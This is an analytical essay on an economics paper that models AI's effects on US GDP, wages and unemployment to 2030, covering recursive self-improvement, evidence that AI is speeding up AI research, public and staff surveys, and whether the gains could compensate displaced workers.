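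Real research involves more cognitive work than the paper assumes. Suppose it consisted entirely of cognitive tasks and researchers used AI as much as other cognitive workers do in the extreme scenario. By a rough calculation from the paper's results, research in 2030 would then be about 90 percent above the no-AI path instead of 32 percent. The stock of ideas would be a little under 2 percent larger, an increase nearly three times the paper's figure but still small next to a 32 percent rise in GDP. A much larger effect by 2030 would require AI to multiply research several times over within a year or two.

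Because the model fixes research spending as a share of GDP, companies also can't spend more on research when AI makes it more profitable. On the other hand, the model assumes that the whole economy uses every new idea immediately. In practice, a drug discovered in 2029 would still be in clinical trials in 2030, and a better machine tool would have to be manufactured and sold before it made anyone more productive.

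According to Anthropic, more than one economist who read the draft argued that the model may underestimate how much AI could speed up technological progress. Anthropic lists this criticism as unresolved. The paper describes its innovation effects as "likely a lower bound" because it omits some of the feedback between research and automation.

### AI that improves AI

The model's most important omission is that research never makes AI better. If researchers discovered a much more efficient way to train AI in 2028, the model would add the discovery to the general stock of ideas, but AI in 2029 would still be exactly as capable as the scenario had specified. The affected mass, the diffusion share and the gain per instance all follow preset paths.

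This matters for recursive self-improvement (AI building better AI), which Anthropic thinks the extreme scenario would probably require. Korinek and colleagues write that its benefits can be thought of as "hard-coded" into the gain per instance, and add in a footnote that this channel deserves further exploration. By the paper's TFP formula, raising that gain from 0.45 to 0.80 log points, as the extreme scenario does, adds about 0.048 log points to productivity in 2030, roughly thirteen times as much as the extra ideas add. Faster AI research would presumably also expand the range of tasks AI can affect, and Korinek and colleagues set that range by assumption too.

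The finding that faster research adds little concerns research in general, and only until 2030. It doesn't mean that AI research done by AI would have little effect on the economy. The model can show what would happen if self-improvement produced a certain gain by 2030, but not whether it would, or how many chips and researchers it would take. The gain's path is also an assumption. It rises by the same 0.10 each year in the extreme scenario, but if better AI sped up the next improvement, the gain could start slowly and then accelerate.

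### When growth becomes explosive

The model includes one feedback loop. New ideas make the economy larger, a larger economy does more research, and more research produces more ideas. This loop is too weak to cause runaway growth. An extra 1 percent of ideas raises GDP, and so research, by about 1 percent. That eventually adds another 0.35 percent to the stock of ideas, then 0.12 percent, then 0.04 percent. Including the initial 1 percent, the total increase is about 1.5 percent.

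If each round were larger than the one before, growth would keep accelerating. Economists call this explosive growth, or a singularity if output would become infinite in a finite time. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones showed in 2019 how automation could produce it. If machines can do all the research, its pace no longer depends on the slowly growing number of human researchers. Higher output pays for more machines, which produce more ideas, which raise output again. Whether growth explodes then depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find.

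Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, add the links between different fields of research. Better software makes AI more capable, for example, and more capable AI can help design chips, which make software research faster. The paper's term for this is the technological feedback loop. There is also an economic feedback loop, in which higher output finances more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. Korinek and colleagues include only the economic loop.

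In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues find that fully automating software research, along with 5 percent of the tasks in other sectors, leads to a singularity within six years. Task bottlenecks don't prevent it if automation advances fast enough. Korinek also co-authored this paper, and Jones co-authored the 2019 one, so the 2030 model's slow research channel is a simplification by economists who have also studied explosive growth.

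The two 2026 papers don't necessarily disagree about 2030. Six years is longer than the three and a half years from mid-2026 to the start of 2030, and in an explosive process most of the growth comes near the end. The simulation also starts with software research that needs no people. Its result shows how much can depend on a loop that the 2030 model omits, but it isn't evidence that AI can already do this research without people.

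### How fast AI research is moving

AI improves partly because companies use more computing power to train it and partly because researchers find better algorithms, which achieve the same results with less computing. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) put models that had taken different tests on a single scale of capability and estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that better algorithms have dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. Sam McCandlish, the company's chief architect, wrote that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

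These findings make self-improvement more plausible, because AI systems doing research could do little to speed up progress that came almost entirely from building more data centers. But the findings don't show that software alone would be enough. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and Kaplan considers it perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Some new algorithms also work well only in very large training runs, so part of the measured progress may have depended on growing computing power. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) expects this to weaken the case for a feedback loop only slightly.

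Neither the sixfold improvement nor Kaplan's account can be used directly in the economic model. A sixfold fall in the computing needed to reach a given capability doesn't make an office worker six times as productive. In the experiments described earlier, each year of progress in AI models cut the time a task took by 8 percent, which gives a rough idea of how much smaller the productivity gain is. If AI progress doubled in speed and its effect on tasks doubled too, the extreme scenario's gain per instance would reach about 1.03 log points in 2030 instead of 0.80. By the paper's formula, AI would then raise TFP by about 16 percent instead of 13. The extra effect is modest because people still do most of the economy's tasks. Faster AI research would change the 2030 results dramatically only if it also extended AI to more tasks or led people to use it for more of the tasks it can do.

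### Whether AI is already speeding it up

The most direct evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over 11 weeks, the evaluators examined data on Anthropic's models, computing power and staff, and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80 percent of the acceleration to help from AI (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). They found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the following year.

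The size of the speedup is very uncertain. Estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how the evaluators analyzed the benchmarks, and the figure fell to 1.4 when they included other companies' models. Much of the evidence concerned tasks with clear answers, so it may not apply well to messier work. Outsiders also can't fully check the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative.

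The 80 percent is also open to dispute. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that a company whose researchers become more productive will give them more computers for experiments, and that counting those computers brings AI's share below half. In his formula, progress is proportional to research labor to the power 0.55 times computing power to the power 0.45. Doubling the pace would therefore take about three and a half times as much labor if computing power stayed the same, or twice as much of both. This is a serious objection to using the estimate to predict growth, because researchers can share AI-written code almost for free, while someone has to build the extra computers.

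The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist proposes a different cause in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models trained by large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error. Anthropic's doubled in late 2025, perhaps for the same reason. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates an industry-wide acceleration of about 90 percent to April 2024 and notes that it roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models. AI agents could do little research then, so progress can evidently double in speed without them. A one-time change in training methods would also give less reason to expect further acceleration than AI that keeps getting better at research.

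Others take the evidence as a sign that self-improvement has begun. Anthropic's safety policy defines "dramatic acceleration" as progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, with AI plausibly the cause. The company told prospective investors that it might soon reach this threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concludes from METR's findings that it already has, and warns that simply extrapolating a compounding acceleration would imply superintelligence within a year. That extrapolation assumes that neither limited computing power nor harder problems will slow progress, and a model of recursive self-improvement would have to address whether they do.

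This evidence supports the reviewers who thought the research channel might be too weak, but it comes from one company improving one kind of product. It is relevant to the paths of AI capabilities that Korinek and colleagues set by hand, but hardly at all to how fast AI will help discover drugs, materials or better ways to build houses. To link those paths to research, they would need regular data on how much AI research AI does and how much computing power it uses. Anthropic proposes to track both in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*.

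## The survey of US adults and the interactive tool

Korinek and colleagues chose the 2030 inputs for the three scenarios themselves. To find out what other people would choose, they surveyed 10,980 US adults in August 2026 and ran the model on the answers. The median result is close to the substantial scenario, with GDP 8.6 percent above the no-AI path and unemployment at 4.6 percent. Respondents answered five questions about AI and job search rather than forecasting GDP or unemployment, so the result depends on how the researchers turned those answers into model inputs.

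### Who answered

Morning Consult put the questions to its online panel in eight daily samples of about 2,000 people between August 11 and 23, after three pilot surveys of similar size. Because some people answered more than once, the authors kept only each person's first response. This reduced 16,395 completed questionnaires to 10,980, according to a Korean summary of the authors' later work on the survey, 박정환 (2026), *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구*. The authors then weighted the responses to match the adult population by age, gender, education, race, region and income.

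The panel consists of people who signed up to take surveys online, so it leaves out adults who don't use the internet, and weighting may not correct for that. The answers were fairly stable when Morning Consult repeated the questions with 7,613 adults in September. The largest change was a rise from 39 to 44 percent in the share who expected AI to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030.

Each respondent answered questions about either 2027 or 2030, chosen at random. The economic results use only people who got the 2030 version and answered all five questions, because the model needs all five inputs from the same person. That left 3,259 people, about six in ten of those who got the 2030 version. Between 12 and 21 percent chose "not sure", depending on the question. People without a firm view of AI are therefore mostly missing from the GDP and unemployment figures.

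### From answers to inputs

The first question listed eight tasks and asked when AI would be able to do each as well as a skilled professional, whether or not anyone would use it for that. In order of difficulty, as respondents ranked them, the tasks were writing routine business emails, doing a small business's books, preparing a tax return, negotiating a routine contract, building and maintaining a software product, carrying out a publishable scientific study, running a small online business without employees, and making a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize. The affected mass is the share of these tasks that a respondent expects AI to do by 2030, multiplied by 0.95 and by 0.62. The 0.95 leaves a little cognitive work that people will go on doing in person, and 0.62 is the share of cognitive occupations in the economy. Someone who expects AI to do six of the eight tasks gets

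m = 6/8 × 0.95 × 0.62 = 0.44.

The other four conversions are just as simple:

- For the diffusion share, respondents chose a range for the share of AI-capable tasks that people will regularly use AI for at work. The authors took the middle of the range, so "25–49 percent" became 0.37.
- For the automation share, respondents said who would do each of five of the tasks. AI working alone counts as 1, AI with workers checking as one half, and workers with AI's help as 0. The authors left out tasks that workers would do alone and averaged the rest.
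- For the gain per instance, respondents compared the time a task takes with and without AI. "About a quarter of the time" became ln(4), or 1.39. If they said AI made no difference or slowed people down, the gain was zero.
- For the search discount, they estimated how many months someone who loses a job to AI would need to find one in a different occupation. The authors multiplied the normal discount of 0.17 by three months, the normal length of a job search, and divided by the answer.

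The model also needs a reinstatement ratio, a posting speed, a degree of wage rigidity and an elasticity of capital supply. The survey had no questions about these, so the authors used the substantial scenario's values for everyone.

| Input for 2030 | Median answer | Middle half of answers | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affected mass | 0.44 | 0.20 to 0.59 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
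| Diffusion share | 0.40 | 0.22 to 0.61 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Automation share | 0.47 | 0.25 to 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Gain per instance, log points | 0.44 | 0.09 to 1.02 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| Search discount | 0.064 | 0.025 to 0.111 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.04 |

### What people expect

The paper reports answers on four of the eight tasks. In the table, each date includes everyone who gave an earlier one.

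| Percent of US adults who say AI can do the task | Already | By 2027 | By 2030 | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine business emails and documents | 53 | 65 | 75 | 19 |
| A working software product | 24 | 38 | 58 | 27 |
| A small online business with no employees | 19 | 32 | 52 | 32 |
| A Nobel-level scientific discovery | 12 | 22 | 39 | 40 |

Few respondents gave answers in the middle of the range. 39 percent expect the Nobel-level discovery by 2030 and 40 percent say it will never happen, which leaves about a fifth who expect it after 2030. On time savings, about 30 percent said AI saves no time even on a task that suits it, while 49 percent said it cuts the time at least in half. The median of 0.44 falls between these two groups, and relatively few people hold a view close to it.

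Korinek and colleagues describe a "median American" who expects AI to handle six of the eight tasks but expects people to use it for only two fifths of what it can do. They calculated each median separately, so possibly no respondent gave all five median answers.

### What the answers imply for the economy

The authors ran the model once for each of the 3,259 respondents and took the median of each result.

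| At the start of 2030 | Median | Middle half of respondents | Substantial scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP, percent above the no-AI path | 8.6 | 3 to 19 | 8.3 |
| GDP growth over twelve months, percent | 5.3 | 3 to 10 | 5.4 |
| Average wage, percent above the no-AI path | 2.6 | 0 to 13 | 2.1 |
| Labor share, percent | 57.2 | 55 to 59 | 56.1 |
| Cognitive employment, percent change since mid-2026 | −4.2 | −9 to −1 | −3.9 |
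| Unemployment rate, percent | 4.6 | 4 to 6 | 4.6 |

The medians are close to the substantial scenario, but the inputs behind them differ. With the median answers, AI takes part in 17.6 percent of the economy's task instances and does about 8 percent alone, compared with 12 percent and 9 percent in the scenario. The public expects AI to be more capable but to replace workers less often, so the labor share is a percentage point higher than in the scenario.

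The answers of a quarter of respondents imply an average wage at least 13 percent above the no-AI path. That is more than the 9.7 percent in the extreme scenario, although most of these answers imply a much smaller rise in GDP than that scenario does. They presumably combine large time savings with little automation.

In the survey by Karger and colleagues, members of the public forecast growth directly. Their median was about 2.5 percent a year, well below the substantial scenario's average, so the model's GDP figures don't represent the public's forecast. The gap may exist because many people have never worked out what their views on AI would mean for growth. But they may also expect obstacles that the five questions don't cover, in which case the direct forecast better reflects what they believe.

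### Why the tool says 10 percent

Anthropic gives different figures for the same survey in the tool, where it says the typical respondent's answers imply GDP 10 percent above the no-AI path and unemployment of "around 5%". Neither the tool nor the paper explains why these figures differ from 8.6 and 4.6 percent.

The tool's figures probably come from running the model once on the five median answers. The paper's introduction describes the calculation that way, but its appendix describes a separate run for each respondent. Using the median answers in the paper's exact equations, without unemployment or new ideas, gives a GDP gap of 10.8 percent. Slow job search lowers the gap from 8.9 to 8.3 percent in the substantial scenario, so a similar reduction here would leave roughly 10 percent. Unemployment would probably be slightly higher than in that scenario, because somewhat more people have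 to change occupation and each finds the change harder. This is an inference, and the 5 percent could simply be 4.6 rounded up.

The two methods give different answers because the model multiplies the inputs together. Suppose one respondent puts the affected mass at 0.20 and the diffusion share at 0.61, a second says 0.44 and 0.40, and a third says 0.59 and 0.22. The median answers are 0.44 and 0.40, and their product is 17.6 percent of task instances. But multiplying each person's answers first gives 12.2, 17.6 and 13.0 percent, with a median of 13.0. People who give a high answer for one input and a low answer for the other pull down the median outcome without changing the median answers. The paper's 8.6 percent better describes what the public's views imply, because it is calculated from each person's own combination of answers.

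### How much depends on the conversion

As a check on the first input, employed respondents also estimated what share of their own working hours goes to tasks that AI will be able to do about as well as they can by 2030. The median answer among cognitive workers was 27 percent, whereas the list of eight tasks implies 71 percent. Korinek and colleagues note that surveys about new technology often find such a gap between what people expect for their own work and for work in general.

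People may well underestimate how much of their own job AI could do. But the conversion from eight tasks to 71 percent of cognitive work has little support. Each task counts for about 12 percent of all cognitive work, so making a Nobel-level discovery counts as much as writing routine emails and documents. The list omits teaching, nursing, selling and managing, although people in those jobs make up much of the cognitive group. If the 27 percent is right, the affected mass is only 0.17 (0.27 × 0.624), which is below the modest scenario's 0.20.

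Answers to the question about adoption may also be too high. The survey asked what share of tasks people will regularly use AI for. A lawyer who uses AI for every second contract uses it regularly, but the diffusion share for that task is 0.50, not 1.

The question about time savings asked about a task that *today's* AI is well suited for, but the authors used the answer as the gain in 2030. Anyone who expects AI to improve has no way to say so, which makes the gain too low. However, the average task that AI affects may benefit less than a well-suited one, which would push the error in the other direction.

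The next table shows how much these readings matter. Its figures are calculated from the paper's exact equations, with the other median answers unchanged, and leave out unemployment and new ideas.

| Reading of the median answers | GDP, percent above the no-AI path |
|---|---|
| The authors' conversion | 10.8 |
| Affected mass of 0.17, from people's own jobs | 3.9 |
| Diffusion share of 0.20, if people use AI for half the instances of the tasks they regularly use it for | 5.2 |
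| Gain of 0.79, if it starts at 0.44 in mid-2026 and grows as in the extreme scenario | 14.8 |

The finding that the public expects something like the substantial scenario is therefore fragile. The first alternative alone brings the result closer to the modest scenario than to the substantial one.

The treatment of respondents who see no time savings is also odd. With a gain of zero and the other median answers, the equations put GDP 5 percent above the no-AI path and the average wage 3 percent below it. This is an extreme case of the so-so automation described earlier, since AI takes over work without making it cheaper. By the paper's own rule, firms would give the automated work back to people, because capital becomes about 4 percent more expensive and labor 3 percent cheaper. The published equations have no step that does this, and the problem affects about three respondents in ten.

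Converting the survey's job-search times into a search discount makes the labor market look worse than respondents said. The median answer of about eight months becomes a discount of 0.064. At that value, an unemployed cognitive worker's chance of finding a job in the other occupations can't exceed 4.9 percent a month (0.064 × 0.76), so someone who relied on those jobs alone would search for more than 20 months on average. An eight-month search would require a discount of at least 0.16, about the modest scenario's value. The mismatch is smaller for people who could move to a different cognitive occupation, such as an accountant who becomes an office manager. Still, unemployment of 4.6 percent is probably higher than the respondents' answers justify.

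### How Anthropic's staff answered

In October 2026 the same five authors published *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), which compares the public's expectations with those of Anthropic's employees. Among the employees, 91 percent expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. More than half expected AI to be able to do at least 80 percent of their current work by then, compared with 5 percent of US workers.

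The company surveyed 1,334 employees from all departments, and 1,093 gave enough answers to run the model. 박정환 reports that their median implied growth rate for 2030 was 17.1 percent, compared with 5.4 percent for the public in the same analysis. The employee median is higher than the 15.4 percent growth in the extreme scenario. The authors state that these answers are neither the company's plans nor its official forecast.

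Different beliefs about time savings contribute most to the gap in implied growth. Among people who use AI at work, 59 percent of Anthropic's staff but only 26 percent of the public said that a suitable task takes a quarter of the time or less with AI. That question was about today's AI, so much of the apparent disagreement about 2030 is about the present. Staff may know better what current systems can do, because they build and use them every day. Their work may also suit AI unusually well, in which case their experience would be a poor guide to the rest of the economy.

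Sacher and colleagues also found that people who expect AI to do more of their own work expect higher unemployment, and that this link is about equally strong in both groups. They conclude that the groups differ mainly in what they expect of AI. The gap in implied growth can't be used to test that conclusion, because the authors put everyone's answers through the same model of the economy. Someone who expects very capable AI but thinks regulation or a shortage of electricity will hold back growth gets the same GDP figure as someone who expects equally capable AI without those limits.

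### The interactive tool

Anthropic published version 1.0 of the tool on September 9, 2026. NPR described it as a way for users to test their own assumptions about the AI boom. The tool first explains, with illustrations, how jobs are bundles of tasks, and then presents the three scenarios. Visitors can answer a shorter version of the survey under five headings. Capabilities corresponds to the affected mass, adoption to the diffusion share, autonomy to the automation share, productivity to the gain per instance, and adjustment to the search discount. According to 박정환, 23,075 people from 146 countries answered this version in the first 48 hours, although the model covers only the United States.

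The tool then shows the economy that a visitor's answers imply and how the answers compare with the public's. Its charts show GDP in 2030, the movement of workers out of cognitive occupations, unemployment and pay in each group, and the division of income between labor and capital. According to the tool, around 10 percent of survey respondents have views in line with the extreme scenario.

The five questions cover AI and job search but not the rest of the economy. Two visitors who give the same answers will get the same wage results even if one thinks investors can finance any number of data centers and the other thinks capital will be scarce. Yet the elasticity of capital supply can determine whether the average wage rises or falls. The paper says that a user of the tool "can set these values freely", but "these values" could mean either the five survey inputs or the remaining settings.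 The tool also gives visitors no way to include government policy, recessions, financial crises or highly capable robots.

### A future with capable AI that mostly assists people

Readers can use the paper's equations to work out cases that the three scenarios don't cover. Suppose AI is as capable, as widely used and as productive as in the extreme scenario, but it does only 30 percent of its task instances alone (an automation share of 0.3), and one new human task appears for every two that it automates (a reinstatement ratio of 0.5). That automation share is not far-fetched, since a quarter of survey respondents gave answers that put it at 0.25 or lower, but it is well below the share in the records of Claude use discussed earlier.

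All the figures for this case are calculated here from Proposition 1, the paper's closed-form solution. They assume that displaced workers find new jobs immediately and leave out the effect of new ideas. AI takes part in 30 percent of task instances (0.50 × 0.60), and the gain on each is 0.80.

The first step is to find how many workers the other occupations would take on. In logs, their employment rises by

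−ln(1 − 0.30 × [1 − 0.5 × 0.3 − 0.7 × e^(−0.4)]) = 0.121,

or about 13 percent. The term with 0.7 is the work that people keep doing with AI's help, and the exponent is half the gain because the elasticity of substitution is 0.5.

The second step gives the labor share:

1 − [0.4 + 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.30 × (e^(−0.4) − 0.5)] × e^(0.5R) = 0.577

R is the rise in capital's rental price. When R is 0.065 log points, investors supply as much capital as firms want, about 21 percent more than on the no-AI path. The labor share falls from 60 percent to just under 58 percent, a drop of 0.0385 log points.

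The wage gap is the sum of the two changes divided by one minus the elasticity of substitution, or (0.1213 − 0.0385) / 0.5 = 0.166. The average wage is therefore 18 percent above the no-AI path. Adding back the 0.0385 gives the gap in output per worker, 0.204, so GDP is about 23 percent higher.

The table compares this case with the extreme scenario's settings and with the two cases in between, all calculated by the same method.

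| Automation share and reinstatement ratio | GDP, percent above the no-AI path | Average wage, percent above the no-AI path | Labor share, percent | Cognitive employment, percent change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0 (extreme settings) | 43 | 6.5 | 45 | −23 |
| 0.9 and 0.5 | 26 | 16.5 | 55 | −10 |
| 0.3 and 0 | 28 | 16 | 54 | −11 |
| 0.3 and 0.5 | 23 | 18 | 58 | −8 |

Workers as a group earn more in the smaller economy. For every $100 of GDP on the no-AI path, they would have earned $60. With the extreme settings, GDP is $143 and they earn $64, while in the case with more assistance, GDP is $123 and they earn $71. Either change alone produces most of the wage gain, because both reduce how much work shifts from people to capital. So someone who expects AI to automate nearly everything it affects can still expect much higher average wages if enough new work appears.

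Slow job search would reduce all of these gains, but by much less in the case with more assistance, because only a third as many people have to leave cognitive occupations as with the extreme settings.

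## Whether the gains could compensate the losers

In the extreme scenario, the economy is a third larger than it would be without AI, but total pay in cognitive occupations is 31 percent lower. Korinek and colleagues calculate that the winners could make up this loss through transfers of about 9 percent of GDP every year and still be better off.

### The sums for the extreme scenario

Suppose GDP on the no-AI path is 100. Labor receives 60, of which 37.4 goes to cognitive occupations, which have 62.4 percent of employment. A 31 percent fall in their income costs them 11.6, while GDP rises by 32.4, almost three times as much. Replacing the 11.6 takes 8.8 percent of the new GDP of 132.4, or about $3.9 trillion a year. Korinek and colleagues compare this to Social Security and Medicare, the federal pension and health programs for older Americans, combined.

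"Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI" states that the rest of the economy would still be more than 20 percent ahead after compensating cognitive workers, but that figure seems to subtract their loss twice. The total rise of 32.4 already includes the loss, because owners of capital and other workers together gain 44 while cognitive workers lose 11.6. If the owners and other workers gave up 11.6, they would keep a gain of 32.4, which is about half of the 62.6 they would have earned without AI.

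The 11.6 also overstates what people lose. It is the fall in total pay in cognitive occupations, so it counts everyone who has left them as earning nothing. By a rough calculation from the paper's results, 5.0 of the 11.6 is the lost pay of people who are unemployed, and 3.4 is lower pay for those still in cognitive jobs. The other 3.1 is the former pay of people who moved to other occupations, who earn more than before in the model. Leaving them out reduces the transfer to about 6.4 percent of GDP, or $2.8 trillion. In reality many of them would take a pay cut, so the right figure is probably between the two estimates.

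### When slower growth is harder to compensate

In a footnote, Korinek and colleagues describe a less favorable case. AI is as capable, as widely used and as productive as in the substantial scenario, but it does 90 percent of its work alone and creates no new tasks for people. Displaced workers have as much trouble changing occupation as in the extreme scenario, and capital is scarcer, with a supply elasticity of 1 instead of 3. GDP is 7.2 percent above the no-AI path, while total labor income falls by 4.3 percent of no-AI GDP. Keeping cognitive incomes level would take 84 percent of the gain in GDP.

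The table compares this case with the three scenarios. Apart from the GDP gains and the 84 percent, the figures are calculated from the paper's results.

| At the start of 2030, percent | Modest | Substantial | Extreme | Footnote case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in GDP, relative to no-AI GDP | 1.6 | 8.3 | 32.4 | 7.2 |
| Loss of cognitive pay, relative to no-AI GDP | 0.1 | 1.7 | 11.6 | 6.0 |
| Loss as a share of the gain | 7 | 21 | 36 | 84 |
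| Transfer needed, relative to actual GDP | 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.8 | 5.6 |

AI does the same amount of work in the footnote case as in the substantial scenario, and GDP is only about one percentage point lower, but the loss to compensate is three and a half times as large. Part of the difference comes from scarce capital, which on its own turns the substantial scenario's small rise in labor income, 0.8 percent of no-AI GDP, into a fall of 1.4 percent. The other changes, which move more work from people to machines or keep people unemployed for longer, deepen the fall to 4.3 percent.

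The economist Alex Tabarrok reached a similar conclusion shortly before the paper appeared. In *How Much Redistribution Will AI Require?* (2026), he calculated the transfer needed after ten years to keep workers' total income at its no-AI level. If AI raises growth from 2 to only 2.1 percent a year and the labor share falls to 56.6 percent, the transfer is 2.7 percent of GDP. That is more than the whole gain, since GDP is only about 1 percent higher than it would be without AI. If growth reaches 10 percent and the labor share falls to 22.9 percent, the transfer is 5.3 percent of GDP, but GDP is more than twice its no-AI level. In a middle case, with growth of 4.1 percent and a labor share of 51.4 percent, workers need no transfer.

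Tabarrok (2026), in *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie*, extended the paper's three scenarios to ten years and found that only the modest one required a transfer to labor as a whole. That finding depends on capital being fairly easy to add. In the paper's extreme scenario, with a capital supply elasticity of 1, labor income in 2030 is below the no-AI path by 10 percent of no-AI GDP, and making up the difference would take about 8 percent of GDP in that scenario. Tabarrok's test also treats workers as a single group, so an electrician's raise offsets an accountant's lost job. He acknowledges that the total hides such differences.

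### Whether compensation happens

A change that could make everyone better off if the winners compensated the losers may still leave millions of people worse off if they don't. In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, Korinek and Stiglitz (2017) wrote that economists set themselves "too easy a goal" when they show only that progress can benefit everybody. Economists also have to explain how to make that happen. If redistribution costs too much, through administration or weaker incentives, compensation may be impossible even when the gains exceed the losses, and the losers have good reason to oppose the technology.

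Korinek and colleagues use the rapid growth of imports from China after 1990 as their example. A 2013 study by David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson found lower wages and higher unemployment in the parts of the United States whose factories competed with those imports. Government payments to those places rose, but by much less than earnings fell. Korinek and colleagues conclude that compensation "mostly does not happen on its own", and that transfers as large as the extreme scenario requires have no precedent as a response to technological change.

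Tabarrok finds this too pessimistic. US unemployment benefits reached about 2.5 percent of GDP in 2020, while the economy was shrinking, and Britain paid slaveowners roughly 5 percent of GDP after it abolished slavery. The British payment was made once, to people with property and political influence, so it is a poor guide to annual payments to laid-off office workers, and the American example is more useful. Full compensation would be unprecedented, but replacing half the lost pay of the extreme scenario's additional unemployed would cost about 1.9 percent of GDP by a rough calculation, which is less than the US spent on unemployment benefits in 2020.

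He also argues that part of the adjustment would come through retirement and young people's choice of occupation, both of which the model largely leaves out. He concedes that this would help little by 2030 but expects it to matter over ten years.

### Who would pay

Jack Clark told NPR that growth as fast as the extreme scenario's would give governments options unimaginable today. "Policymakers should get ready to spend," he said. The federal government collects roughly 17 percent of GDP in taxes. At that share, the extra $10.8 trillion of GDP would bring in about $1.8 trillion a year, less than half the cost of the compensation described in the paper.

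The share would probably fall. Total labor income hardly changes in the extreme scenario, so payroll taxes, which Tabarrok puts at about 6 percent of GDP, would raise almost no extra revenue. Korinek and Lockwood (2026) warn that taxes on labor may erode just when redistribution is most needed. Spending is another difficulty. Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026), in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, estimate that an extra half point of productivity growth a year would reduce federal debt by 39 percent of GDP after 30 years. They call this improvement partly illusory because most of it comes from assuming that pensions, defense and other programs grow more slowly than the economy, whereas Congress has usually let many of these programs keep pace with GDP.

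Governments could tax capital more heavily, since it receives nearly all of the extra income. But most of that income pays for replacing equipment or rewards the investors who financed it. The paper's results imply that raising the whole $3.9 trillion from owners' net returns would require a tax of about 26 percent. Before investment changed, this tax would lower the return from 8.3 to about 6.2 percent, less than the 6.5 percent owners earn without AI. Under the paper's assumptions about how much capital investors supply at each rate of return, they would then have no reason to provide the additional capital that makes the economy so much larger.

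Korinek and Stiglitz found that a tax on capital can compensate workers if the supply of capital responds weakly enough to changes in its return. So in the footnote case, scarce capital increases workers' losses but also makes capital easier to tax.

Tabarrok would cut taxes on wages and raise taxes on consumption, which owners of capital would also pay. If workers account for 45 percent of consumption, each dollar shifted leaves them 55 cents better off, and a shift worth 5 percent of GDP gains them 2.75 percent of GDP. The 45 percent is workers' share of income, which he expects their share of consumption to equal in the long run. But in the extreme scenario's investment boom, owners would be reinvesting much of their income, so workers would account for more of consumption. If their share were 80 percent, they would gain only 20 cents per dollar shifted. Lower wage taxes would also help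 electricians whose pay has risen by a third, but not the unemployed, who Tabarrok agrees would still need payments.

### What Anthropic proposes

Three months before the paper appeared, Anthropic (2026) published an *Economic Policy Framework* for the United States. It has three tiers, with the unemployment rate as the main trigger for each.

| Unemployment | Main measures |
|---|---|
| About 5 percent, with many people changing jobs | Investment accounts for all Americans, partly funded with shares in AI companies; temporary top-up pay for people who take worse-paid jobs (wage insurance); easier entry into licensed occupations; tax credits for firms that retrain and keep workers; training grants; better job matching |
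| About 10 percent | Automatic extension of unemployment benefits; aid for workers in the hardest-hit industries; monthly payments to people whose benefits have run out or who can't find a first job; rules and incentives to manage how fast firms displace workers |
| Above historical peaks | Long-term income support that moves toward the same amount for everyone; more public jobs in fields such as care and education; possibly new taxes and a universal basic income |

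Anthropic also wants better statistics, a government unit to track AI's effects, and modern computer systems for unemployment insurance, all in place before any trigger is reached. It is least definite about the third tier. It lists higher capital gains taxes, consumption taxes and levies on AI use as possible sources of revenue, and public funds that own stakes in AI as a way to share the gains. But it says it is "not yet ready to advocate specific policies". It does not estimate what the measures would cost.

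Some of the first-tier measures would reduce the losses instead of compensating for them. Easier licensing and better training would raise the model's search discount, which largely determines displaced workers' chances. But Anthropic describes the evidence on government retraining as mixed, with better results from short programs tied to particular employers. Wage insurance appears to have raised employment in the United States, but studies in Canada and Germany were less encouraging.

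Unemployment is 4.6 percent in the substantial scenario, which is near the first tier, and 11.9 percent in the extreme scenario, which is past the second. The extreme scenario reaches the third tier if the comparison is with the peak since the Second World War, when annual unemployment has stayed below 10 percent, but not if it is with 1933, when unemployment was about 25 percent.

Unemployment is also an unreliable trigger for income support. In the version of the extreme scenario with fully flexible pay, cognitive workers lose pay instead of jobs, so unemployment would never reach the threshold. Anthropic recognizes that pay can fall while people keep their jobs and recommends watching wages and the labor share as well, but sets no thresholds for them.

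### Doubts about basic income

A universal basic income pays everyone the same amount, so someone who lost nothing receives as much as someone who lost a career. Bourne (2026), writing in Semafor's *Debatable*, argues that it is too early to debate such a program, because mass unemployment from AI hasn't happened and people will move to work in which they keep a comparative advantage. He estimates that paying every American $1,000 a month would cost $3.7 trillion a year, half of the federal budget. That is close to the $3.9 trillion needed for the paper's compensation, but an unemployed office worker who would have earned $106,000 a year would receive $12,000.

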